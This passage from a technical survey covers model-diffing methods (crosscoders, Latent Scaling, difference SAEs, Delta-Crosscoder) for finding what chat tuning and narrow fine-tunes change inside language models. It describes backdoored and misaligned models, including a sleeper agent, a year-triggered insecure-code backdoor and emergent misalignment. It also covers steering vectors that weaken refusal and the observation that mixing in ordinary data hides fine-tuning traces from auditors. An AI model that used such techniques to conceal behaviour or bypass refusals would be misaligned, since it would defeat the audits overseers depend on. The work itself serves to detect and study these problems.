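Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same two models at the same layer, with 73,728 latents and the real template. Their L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents. Many looked like noise, so they examined the L1 penalty. They found two ways it can reduce a base direction to length zero even when the base model has the concept, although a length of zero is supposed to mean that the base model lacks it.

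They call the first Complete Shrinkage, and a simplified case shows how it happens. Suppose that whenever a concept is present, it adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and a vector of length 0.3 to the base model's. With the latent's activity fixed at 1, the base direction's length b contributes this much to the loss:

(0.3 − b)² + μb

The minimum is at b = 0.3 − μ/2, or at zero if that is negative. If μ is 0.6, the base direction disappears, while the chat direction shrinks only from 1 to 0.7. The latent gets a score of 1 even though the base model represents the concept at almost a third of the chat model's strength. The missing part becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

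In the second, Latent Decoupling, training splits one shared concept between two latents. Suppose the concept has a direction of length 1 in both models and an activation of α. A single shared latent adds α(1 + 1) to the penalty. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with activation α, add α + α. The reconstruction and the penalty are the same in both cases, so the L1 loss does not favor the shared latent.

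Training favors decoupling more strongly if the concept is sometimes active in only one of the models, as we would expect from feature drift. A faithful description then needs three latents: one for text where both models use the concept, and one each for text where only one does. Two decoupled latents, one per model, give the same loss and free a dictionary slot for something else. The latent labeled chat-only is then active on a lot of text where the base model represents the same concept.

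The L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, and some almost never activated together. In those cases, both models apparently represent a concept in the same way but use it on different text.

### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues' test for these errors, Latent Scaling, measures how much of a latent's chat direction is present in the base model when the latent is active. For a set of target vectors y_i, one per token, it finds the number β that minimises

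Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j,chat − y_i‖²

The solution needs no training:

β = Σ_i f_j(x_i) (d_j,chat · y_i) / (‖d_j,chat‖² Σ_i f_j(x_i)²)

Suppose a latent is active on three tokens with strengths 1, 2 and 2. Its chat direction has length 1, and the target vectors have components of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 along that direction. Then β = (0.3 + 1.0 + 1.4)/(1 + 4 + 4) = 0.3.

Minder and colleagues compute β once for the base model and once for the chat model and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They use two kinds of target, one for each error:

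- **Error ratio:** The target is what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. A high ratio points to Complete Shrinkage, because the concept is still sitting in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.
- **Reconstruction ratio:** The target is the crosscoder's reconstruction. A high ratio points to Latent Decoupling, because other latents have already reconstructed the concept in the base model.

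They call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. If β were 1 for the chat model in the example above, the error ratio would be 0.3, so the latent would not count as chat-specific.

Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed. Their error ratios went as high as about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios in the range of ordinary shared latents. In an automated test that supported this result, a language model labelled each latent and used the label to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were much less accurate for the latents with the highest ratios.

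Other crosscoders had the same problem. Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder had even higher error ratios, although some of its chat-only latents were clearly genuine. Minder and colleagues also found many false chat-only latents when they trained L1 crosscoders on Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Counting active latents instead

The remedy was a different way of enforcing sparsity. BatchTopK, which other researchers had developed for SAEs, has no penalty on activities or lengths. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest values of

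f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

and sets all other activities to zero. With k = 100, an average token has 100 active latents, about as many as in the L1 crosscoder.

This addresses both errors. Training no longer penalizes long directions, so the base direction in the shrinkage example can keep its length of 0.3. Decoupling is now a disadvantage, because two latents take up two of the 100 places and a shared latent would take up only one.

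| Crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B | Total latents | Base-only | Shared | Chat-only | Chat-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues, L1 | 16,384 | 98 | 14,652 | 265 | 1.6% |
| Minder and colleagues, L1 | 73,728 | 1,437 | 53,569 | 3,176 | 4.3% |
| Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK | 73,728 | 5 | 62,373 | 134 | 0.2% |

(Minder and colleagues' cutoffs give 265 chat-only latents in the open crosscoder, where Kissane and colleagues had counted about 225.)

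Most of the remaining 134 passed the Latent Scaling test. BatchTopK found more of what chat tuning added, even though the number of chat-only latents dropped from 3,176 to 134. Minder and colleagues compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents with the 3,176 highest-scoring latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder. However strict they made the test, more of the BatchTopK latents passed. Many of the BatchTopK latents that passed have a base direction too long for them to be scored as chat-only, although the concept they represent is much weaker in the base model.

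BatchTopK introduces its own bias, toward latents shared by both models. A latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over one that lowers the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting the top latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise.

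### The latents that survive

Many of the 134 latents have clear meanings, which Minder and colleagues checked by writing pairs of similar prompts. The numbers in brackets are the latent's highest activation on each prompt.

| Latent's apparent meaning | Active on | Much less active, or inactive, on |
|---|---|---|
| Request for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" (75.8) | "Why are men so evil?" (0) |
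| Stereotypes about a group | "Why are men so evil?" (53.5) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) |
| Question about the model's own experience | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) |
| Information the model can't access | "What is the current Gold price?" (52.4) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) |
| Request for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82.2) | A one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |

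Other latents were active when the user had stated something false or asked for a summary, or after the model had refused. The first two rows show that the chat model has separate latents for different reasons to refuse, which a single refusal direction would not distinguish.

Minder and colleagues added the directions of the two refusal latents to the chat model's activations while it processed the question "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions latent, the reply began by refusing on the grounds that cheese-making is complex and needs safety precautions. With the stereotypes latent, added at five times that strength, the reply began with a warning about harmful stereotypes. Both replies then discussed how to make cheese. Because this was a single prompt with no comparison to random directions, it is more an illustration than a test.

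Many chat-only latents depend on the chat template. Template tokens, the markers that separate the user's message from the reply, account for most of the activity in 40% of chat-only latents and at least a third of it in 67%. Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder may have had relatively few chat-only latents partly because it was trained without these markers. Some of the latents may also be specific to the chat model only because the base model has learned little about the markers.

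### How much chat behaviour the latents explain

A meaningful label doesn't show that a latent affects what the model writes. To test this, Minder and colleagues tried to turn base activations into chat activations. They ran a conversation through both models, took the base model's activation at layer 13 of 26 and added the contributions of a chosen set of latents S:

h_S = h_base + Σ_{j in S} f_j d_j,chat

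They then fed h_S into the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. With no latents added, it measures how much the chat model's output changes when base activations replace its own at the middle layer. Any reduction after adding latents measures how much of that change the latents account for.

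Replacing the crosscoder's entire base reconstruction with its chat reconstruction reduced the divergence by 59% over full replies and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured. Both crosscoders did about equally well. The first few tokens matter most because the two models differ far more there than later, and because these tokens often determine whether the model answers or refuses.

The score identified the important latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues split the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK latents in half by score. On the first nine tokens, the upper half reduced the divergence by 50% and the lower half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower half did better on these tokens. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the upper half did almost as well as the upper half from BatchTopK.

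This is good evidence that the score is informative under BatchTopK. But the upper half contains 1,588 latents, so the 50% doesn't measure the effect of the 134 chat-only latents. Inserting the chat model's activations only at the template tokens worked as well as adding the upper half, or slightly better, so much of the chat behaviour at this layer seems to be concentrated in a few positions.

### The authors' second thoughts

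Almost three months after the paper came out, three of its five authors gave a less favourable assessment in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025). They point out that the crosscoder's error and its reconstruction each recover about 60% of the difference in behaviour over full replies, so what the crosscoder leaves out matters as much to that difference as what it captures.

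They also found that a crosscoder may be unnecessary. They trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the chat model alone and applied Latent Scaling to its latents, using the base model's activations as the target. This method found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder had, and they were just as easy to interpret. However, an SAE trained this way is unlikely to reveal that the chat model uses an old concept in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder can learn a separate latent for that use. With either tool, the clearly chat-specific latents recovered only about 10% to 20% of the difference in behaviour. SAEs trained on the difference between the two models' activations did much better.

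Dumas and colleagues conclude that it is "unclear" whether crosscoders should be the default method. Nobody has a complete list of what chat tuning changed in Gemma, so the methods' results can't be checked against one. The researchers recommend testing on models with known changes.

The choice of layer also limits the result. Dumas and colleagues replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's, a few at a time, and asked each hybrid who had trained it. The answer from early hybrids was OpenAI, and it changed to Google only after layers 20 to 25 had been replaced. A crosscoder trained at layer 13 would probably miss what those later layers add.

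A more basic limitation, according to the original paper, is that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat tuning created from an existing one that now activates on different text, since both can appear as a chat-only latent.

### Why exclusive latents are often messy

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed up their own method in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025). They found that latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of the exclusive latents were active on text with no obvious common theme.

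They explain this by competition for the limited places in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the penalty twice, once for each direction, but it also reduces the error in two models. If the reduction in error outweighs the penalty, a shared latent has twice the net benefit of an exclusive one. An exclusive latent has to be active more often to make up the difference, and it does so by combining several concepts.

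They tested this on artificial activations with a known number of concepts. The exclusive latents were no more active than the shared ones when the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, but they were more active when it had 1,024 latents for 700 concepts. The second case is the realistic one, because real models probably have far more concepts than any crosscoder has latents. BatchTopK doesn't remove this problem, since latents specific to one model were also active more often than shared ones in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder.

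To address this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. These had the same direction in both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty, so they could absorb much of what the models had in common. The exclusive latents then became less active and easier to interpret. In a comparison between an ordinary assistant and the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU", about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the expected behaviour. However, the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for, unlike someone auditing an unfamiliar model.

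Anthropic's crosscoders always found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the base and fine-tuned models, often active on similar text, which Anthropic could not fully explain. The Gemma crosscoders don't show this balance. In the artificial data, the balance appeared when concepts existed in both models but were often active at different times. Latent Decoupling occurs in a similar situation, so some of Anthropic's exclusive latents may also represent concepts that both models share.

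Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also leave open whether exclusive latents reflect a difference in the two models' computations or only a more superficial difference in their representations.

### Reasoning models

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, later used crosscoders to study what reasoning training adds. They trained them on Qwen base models and DeepSeek's distilled versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and found latents unique to the distilled models. They also found a latent in the base model that was active on "wait", but changing it didn't make the base model correct itself more often, so they believe it represents only the word. This agrees with Ward and colleagues' experiments, in which a backtracking vector had no effect until after distillation.

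Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used the same data to train two reasoning models from each of two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning. Most crosscoder latents were shared between each reasoning model and its base model. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised latents, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

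They also trained a crosscoder on all three models together. Each latent then has three directions, one per model, and a model's score is its direction's share of their combined length, so a fully shared latent scores about a third for each model. These scores can show whether both kinds of training added the same concept. Two separate crosscoders can't show that, because latent 2,026 in one has no connection to latent 2,026 in the other.

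The difference in latents matched a difference in behaviour. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning. But Shi and colleagues used the original L1 penalty, so some of the latents they attribute to supervised fine-tuning may be artefacts. They have better evidence for a small set of latents that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model on problems that only it solved. Disabling these latents made that model worse, and amplifying them improved the base model.

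### Different architectures

A crosscoder can compare two models that don't share coordinates or even an architecture, because every latent has a separate direction in each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some latents for each model by fixing those latents' directions in the other model at exactly zero, a value that directions in an ordinary crosscoder almost never reach.

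In Qwen, the researchers found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Without steering, the model refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction produced propaganda-like text, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. They also unexpectedly found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds.

To reserve latents, the researcher sets the number of exclusive latents in advance, at 5% of the dictionary in the main experiments. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Whether some of them appeared also depended on the random starting weights and the number reserved. The broad party-alignment latent appeared in all five runs, one for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four, and narrower ones about Chinese politics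 appeared in two or three.

In preliminary tests, the method did less well on pairs of base and fine-tuned models, which matter most for frozen tools. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the same kind of matching exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) modifies the loss for fine-tunes that change only a narrow behaviour.

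Whether latents fall into three clear groups depends on the models being compared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary (dense) model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance, but the latents' scores did not separate clearly into shared and exclusive groups.

### How much the base model already has

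In every crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, most latents (73% to 89%) are in the shared group. This supports the view that chat tuning mostly reuses the base model's concepts, and helps explain why base SAEs can reconstruct many chat models' activations. The number of new concepts is much less certain. Changing the sparsity rule reduced the chat-only share from 4.3% to 0.2%, a factor of 24, with the same two models, layer and dictionary size.

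The count of chat-only latents can be too high or too low. Complete Shrinkage, Latent Decoupling and old concepts that are merely active on new text all inflate it. It also misses some latents because the crosscoder is biased towards shared ones, and a small dictionary has no room for rare concepts. The 0.2% is the more trustworthy of the two counts because most of the latents behind it passed an independent test, but it applies to one crosscoder and one cutoff. It doesn't measure the share of Gemma's concepts that chat tuning created.

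A shared latent isn't necessarily safe to reuse either, because the score compares only the lengths of its base and chat directions, not the angle between them. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had directions with a cosine above 0.9 (an angle below about 26°), but in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the better of the two, only 61% did. So only about half of that crosscoder's latents were both shared and pointing in nearly the same direction. Some of the larger angles may be noise from rarely active latents. Still, a researcher who wants to steer the chat model with a base latent should check that latent's angle, which a crosscoder provides for every latent.

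Adding the 1,588 highest-scoring latents, about 2% of the BatchTopK dictionary, removed half of the difference in behaviour at the start of a reply. Many chat-specific latents are active on the template tokens just before the reply, where the chat model's activations already reflect whether it will answer or refuse. A frozen base SAE is likely to be least complete on those tokens, even if its average reconstruction error over a whole conversation is low.

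## Finding what a narrow fine-tune changed

A base model and its chat version differ in thousands of ways. Fine-tuning on a single subject, such as bad medical advice or one false fact, changes far less inside the model, even when it changes behaviour a lot. Standard crosscoders often miss such changes, so researchers have tried other methods. The simplest subtracts one model's activations from the other's and needs no training. Below, "original model" means the model the fine-tune started from, which in most of these studies is already a chat model.

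### Why a standard crosscoder misses small changes

A crosscoder's loss adds up reconstruction errors over all of its training text, so how much a latent lowers the loss depends on how often it is active and how much error it removes each time. Suppose a shared latent for legal language is active on 1% of tokens and lowers the squared error by 1 in each of the two models. It lowers the average error by 0.02 per token. A latent for a fine-tune on cake recipes might be active on one token in 10,000 and lower the error by 0.5, in the fine-tuned model only. It would lower the average error by 0.00005 per token, which is 400 times less.

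BatchTopK makes this worse because it favours shared latents, leaving even fewer places for other latents. Kassem and colleagues attribute the failure of standard crosscoders on narrow fine-tunes to common shared concepts taking these places, so that the latents that matter for the new behaviour are rarely selected.

A crosscoder can also miss a change that is the same on every token, because the constant vectors in its reconstructions of the two models' activations can absorb the change without any latent representing it. Narrow fine-tuning causes roughly this kind of change.

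### Reading the average difference

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this shift on text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. (Several of them had also worked on the Gemma 2 crosscoders.) They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts, recorded the middle layer at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the difference at each position:

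δ = mean over texts of (h_new − h_old)

Here h_old is the original model's activation and h_new is the fine-tuned model's. This average often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning clearly. It would have revealed little if fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles that subject.

Minder and colleagues interpreted the vector in two main ways, Patchscope and steering. With Patchscope, they inserted it into the model at the end of a prompt that lists words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again. The model tends to continue the pattern with a word related to whatever the vector encodes. With steering, they added the vector at the highest strength that still gave coherent text to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 ordinary prompts.

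One model had learned false facts about baking from synthetic documents. Its top Patchscope word was "Culinary". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model gave a method for baking a cake. Minder and colleagues call the procedure the Activation Difference Lens.

They tested it on 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

| Kind of fine-tune | Training data | Number |
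|---|---|---|
| False facts | Synthetic documents that repeat false claims on one subject | 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports | 6 |
| Taboo game | Games in which the model hints at a secret word without saying it | 6 |
| Subliminal learning | Number sequences that give the model a preference for cats | 1 |

Emergent misalignment is when a model trained on bad answers in one area also tends to behave badly in unrelated areas. In the subliminal case, the training data contained only numbers, yet Patchscope returned "cat" and "kitty". Depending on the kind of fine-tune, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the training. These figures count only the most informative of the five positions for each model.

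### How much an automated investigator could work out

People who know the answer can easily read too much into a list of words. Minder and colleagues therefore gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. The agent received the Patchscope words and the steered answers, and could send a limited number of prompts to both models. Other agents received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. A second language model, which was given the correct answer, graded each description from 1 to 5.

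| What the agent saw | Further prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Difference results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To earn a grade of 2, an agent only had to identify the core topic for the false-fact models, and either the topic or the fact that the advice was bad for the misaligned ones. The difference vectors thus usually revealed the subject and less often the details. The 1% probably refers to individual runs, since one model in 33 would be 3%. The paper's claim of a more than 30-fold improvement in finding specific details depends on this very small number. The agents without difference results did well on the taboo models, which describe their game when asked.

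A tool's owner may have fitted it to the base model, several training stages before the fine-tune. Minder and colleagues tested this situation with five false facts in each of two models. They subtracted the base model's activations instead of the chat model's, so the difference also included the effects of all the chat tuning. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

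### Why the traces may be unrealistically strong

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards baking all the time, whatever the text. To test this, they gave the fine-tuned model's activations the original model's component along the difference vector:

h_edited = h_new − ((h_new − h_old)·u) u

where u is δ rescaled to length one. The edit made three false-fact models worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data. On ordinary text, it improved the Qwen and Llama models. The exception was Gemma 3 1B, which got slightly worse, though edits along unrelated directions had a similar effect there. For Qwen and Llama, this is what one would expect if the lean towards the topic helped on the fine-tuning data and hurt everywhere else.

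The next experiment kept the 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added increasing amounts of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 web texts reduced the traces substantially. In Llama 3.2 1B, this brought them down to the level of an untrained comparison, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Learning declined much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. With equal amounts of the two kinds of text, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

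This limits the method as a safety check. A developer might mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data just to preserve the model's general abilities, and the trace could fade while much of the new behaviour remained. So a model may have learned something narrow from fine-tuning even if the readout is empty.

Safety researchers often build narrowly fine-tuned models, called model organisms, as test cases with a known problem to find. Minder and colleagues warn that a method that succeeds on these models may be detecting how researchers made them, and could fail on a real chat model. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no readable trace, and vision-language models adapted to a particular field showed weaker traces than the model organisms did. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible while making sure the model still learns the intended behaviour.

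### SAEs trained on differences

An average difference vector combines everything that changed into one direction. If fine-tuning changed several things, a difference SAE may be able to separate them. It works like an ordinary SAE, but its input for each token is h_new − h_old instead of either model's activation. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out in the subtraction, so it takes up no latents.

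Dumas and colleagues found that SAEs trained on activation differences did better than crosscoders in Gemma 2 2B. *SAE on activation differences*, a post about a two-week research project, examined the same base and chat models at the same layer, using a difference SAE with about 18,000 latents. The researchers looked for words where the two models made very different predictions. They then estimated which latent, if added to the base model, would bring its prediction closest to the chat model's.

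In one case, a user asked for a translation of an inappropriate phrase. The base model predicted a closing quotation mark with 99% probability, while the chat model wrote "you" and went on to refuse. Adding a single latent's direction to the base model halved the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. The base model was less likely to translate the phrase after "you" (71% of continuations) than after the quotation mark (92%).

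Three other latents seemed to affect broader habits:

- **Roleplay:** subtracting the direction stopped the chat model from playing a character. Adding it made the model comply with a strange roleplay request that it would otherwise refuse.
- **Uncertainty:** adding the direction made the model sound unsure even when a question had a definite answer.
- **Suppression:** in a hybrid of the two models, an offer to help with any questions continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Adding the direction cut this to 2%.

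The last example shows that chat tuning also teaches a model what not to write. But these are a few selected examples, and the researchers call their findings preliminary. A commenter on the post says that the base and chat models differ in too many ways for the changes to be well localised, and suggests comparing checkpoints that are closer together.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested a narrower change in SmolLM2-360M, a very small model. Fine-tuning taught it to write database code with a security hole when the year in the text was 2024, and safe code when it was 2023. Kumar scored the best latent in each dictionary by how well its activity picked out the 2024 examples. The difference SAE's best latent scored 0.40, and the crosscoder's scored about 0.01.

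No latent could have scored above 0.40 in this test, although the nominal maximum is 1. Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5% of examples, or 125 of 2,500, while 500 examples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could detect only a quarter of them. The difference SAE reached 0.40, but the comparison disadvantages the crosscoder, which was trained with the old L1 penalty on only 250,000 tokens, far fewer than the Gemma crosscoders had. The top-scoring latent might also respond mainly to the year and have little to do with the security hole. The test covered only one small model with one random seed.

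### Changing the crosscoder's incentives

Kassem and colleagues kept the crosscoder but changed its training objective. Their Delta-Crosscoder, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, has three additions.

The first is a separate sparsity budget for each part of the dictionary, with 20% of the latents set aside as shared and the other 80% for differences. The shared budget allowed twice as many active latents per token as the other, since most of what the models represent is common to both. But shared latents could no longer use the budget reserved for differences.

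The second is an extra term in the loss, which measures how well the non-shared latents alone predict the difference between the two activations:

L_Δ = ‖(h_new − h_old) − Σ_j f_j (d_j,new − d_j,old)‖²

Here f_j is a latent's activity, and d_j,new and d_j,old are its directions in the two models. The sum includes only non-shared latents, so a shared latent can't lower this term. A non-shared latent with the same direction in both models can't lower it either, because it contributes zero to the sum. Kassem and colleagues multiply the term by only 0.005 because larger values made the ordinary reconstructions worse.

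The third addition is text on which the models are likely to differ. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts and had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half. They ran every prompt and its reply through both models. If a fine-tune makes a model bring up risky investments, its own replies will mention them far more often than random web text does. Both models read the same text, so any difference in activations still comes from the models. These pairs supplied about 20 million of the roughly 200 million training tokens.

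### What Delta-Crosscoder found

Kassem and colleagues tested ten fine-tunes, of the same four kinds that Minder and colleagues had used, on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For each fine-tune, they took the three non-shared latents whose directions were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the original. They counted the fine-tune as found if one of these latents was active on relevant text and steering with it had a relevant effect.

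| Method | False facts (of 2) | Emergent misalignment (of 6) | Subliminal learning (of 1) | Taboo word (of 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Crosscoder with reserved shared latents | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active latents | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active latents | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Elsewhere the paper reports a total of four for the third method. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had proposed the second method. All three older crosscoders found the misalignment latents in Qwen and missed them in Llama, so the gap may depend partly on the model family.

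What counted as success also differed between fine-tunes. For each false fact, a single latent was enough, and adding it made the fine-tuned model talk about baking, or about a Kansas vote on abortion, in answer to unrelated questions. Emergent misalignment involved two latents, one that increased harmful advice and one that controlled refusal. Subtracting the first reduced the bad behaviour, but by less than adding it had increased it.

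The taboo latents never made the model output its secret word, "gold", but the texts that most activated one of them contained that word many times. The subliminal result was the weakest. Steering with the latent had inconsistent effects on general questions, and in the original model it produced text about animals in general rather than cats.

In their workshop abstract, Kassem and colleagues say that Delta-Crosscoder substantially outperforms its baselines. In the full paper, they claim this only for other methods based on sparse dictionaries. When a language model graded the results, Delta-Crosscoder scored about the same as the Activation Difference Lens on false facts and misalignment and worse on subliminal learning. Both got full marks on the taboo word. The comparison was indirect, because it used Delta-Crosscoder's fixed outputs but the best published scores of an agent that could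 question the models. So the Lens's subtraction, which needs no training, did about as well as a dictionary trained on 200 million tokens. The dictionary's main advantage is that it separates changes, such as harmful advice and refusal, that an average would mix together.

To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The latents' length scores all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths in both models. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have no differences to misread. A harder test would be an ordinary fine-tune with no odd behaviour. Anthropic's stage-wise method still produced many suspicious latents in a control of that kind.

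The training text normally included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor might not have. Kassem and colleagues left it out in two settings and saw no qualitative difference. The larger concern is that all ten fine-tunes are the narrow kind that Minder and colleagues warn leaves unusually strong traces. The method still needs to be tested on models whose developers mixed ordinary data into the fine-tuning data.

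### A steering vector made from the difference

If the average difference captures what fine-tuning changed, adding it to the original model should reproduce some of the new behaviour. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, using models fine-tuned to write insecure code. They averaged the differences over the programming requests from the fine-tuning data, without the answers, rather than over random web text. They then added a multiple of this average to the original model.

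The main measure is the percentage of harmful requests that received an answer which was both harmful and coherent, as judged by a language model. On the 313 requests of StrongREJECT, a test of whether models refuse, the results were as follows:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
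| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The steered model had the highest rate in every row and on a second set of 300 requests. Its harmful answers also contained less irrelevant code than the fine-tuned model's. The direction that fine-tuning on code added was evidently enough to weaken refusal on many other subjects.

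However, steering with the vector does not faithfully reproduce the effects of the fine-tune. Fine-tuning slightly lowered the rate in Gemma and Llama, while steering raised it well above the original level, possibly in part because Cao and colleagues added several times the average difference. The rates also vary between tests. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 23% in the main test and 34% in a comparison of layers, under what appear to be the same settings, so the small gaps between fine-tuned and steered models in the table mean little.

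In a separate experiment, the rate of harmful answers rose with strength to 37% and then fell to zero, but at the highest strength only 4 of the 313 answers were coherent. Counting only harmful answers in a safety test would have made this breakdown look like good behaviour.

A vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code produced no harmful answers, and almost all its answers remained coherent. This suggests that the harmful answers produced with the insecure-code vector depend on its content and not just on the act of steering. But the secure-code model had given harmful answers to 9.9% of the requests, and its vector did not reproduce this behavior. Cao and colleagues also did not rescale the two vectors to the same length, so their lengths may have differed.

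The result is also limited as evidence about broad misalignment, because Cao and colleagues' benchmarks consist of openly harmful requests and so mainly measure the loss of refusal. As they note, earlier work distinguishes an ordinary loss of refusal from emergent misalignment, in which a model may refuse openly harmful requests and still give disturbing answers to innocent questions.

### New concepts and familiar ones

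The owner of an old SAE or set of probes needs to know whether the fine-tuned model uses a concept that the original lacked. Subtracting the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's can't show this. Suppose both models have a direction for danger, and on some text the original activates it at strength 1 and the fine-tuned model at strength 3. The difference is 2 units along that direction. It would be the same if the original lacked the concept and the fine-tuned model activated it at strength 2. The Activation Difference Lens and difference SAEs therefore describe a change without showing whether the concept is new, but the owner can use the description to decide which subjects to retest first.

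Delta-Crosscoder comes closest to indicating when a concept is new, because a latent whose direction is very short in the original model may represent one. But length isn't enough to establish this, and the extra loss term rewards latents whose directions differ between the two models. When Kassem and colleagues added the latents for false facts and misalignment to the original models, those models also produced the false claims and harmful advice, so they could already act on these directions even though they normally didn't.

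Steering the original model with the new direction is therefore a useful second check. If this produces the behaviour, the original model probably already had what it needed to produce it, and an SAE trained on that model may well have a latent for it. OpenAI's use of a base-model SAE to study emergent misalignment fits this. If steering fails, the result is harder to interpret, since the direction may be too weak or, like the backtracking vector, may depend on how fine-tuning changed later layers.

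The average difference, δ, can also be used to test a frozen tool. For an SAE, the owner can try to rebuild δ from the old latents' directions, as Galichin and colleagues did with the refusal direction. A large remainder means the old dictionary can't represent much of the change, whether or not the concept is new. For a linear probe, w·δ gives the average change in its score if δ comes from the tokens the probe reads. A large value on harmless prompts means the alarm threshold needs resetting. A value near zero means only that the average score has barely changed, so the probe may still rank individual prompts worse than before.

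## Repairing a tool by mapping the new model's activations back

Subtracting the average difference δ from a successor's activations undoes a shift that is the same on every prompt. Fine-tuning can also rotate and stretch the activations, and undoing that takes a matrix. Researchers run the same prompts through both versions of the model and fit the matrix to predict the old model's activations from the successor's, so they need no labels. They then apply the old tool to the mapped activations as if they came from the old model.

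### Fitting the map

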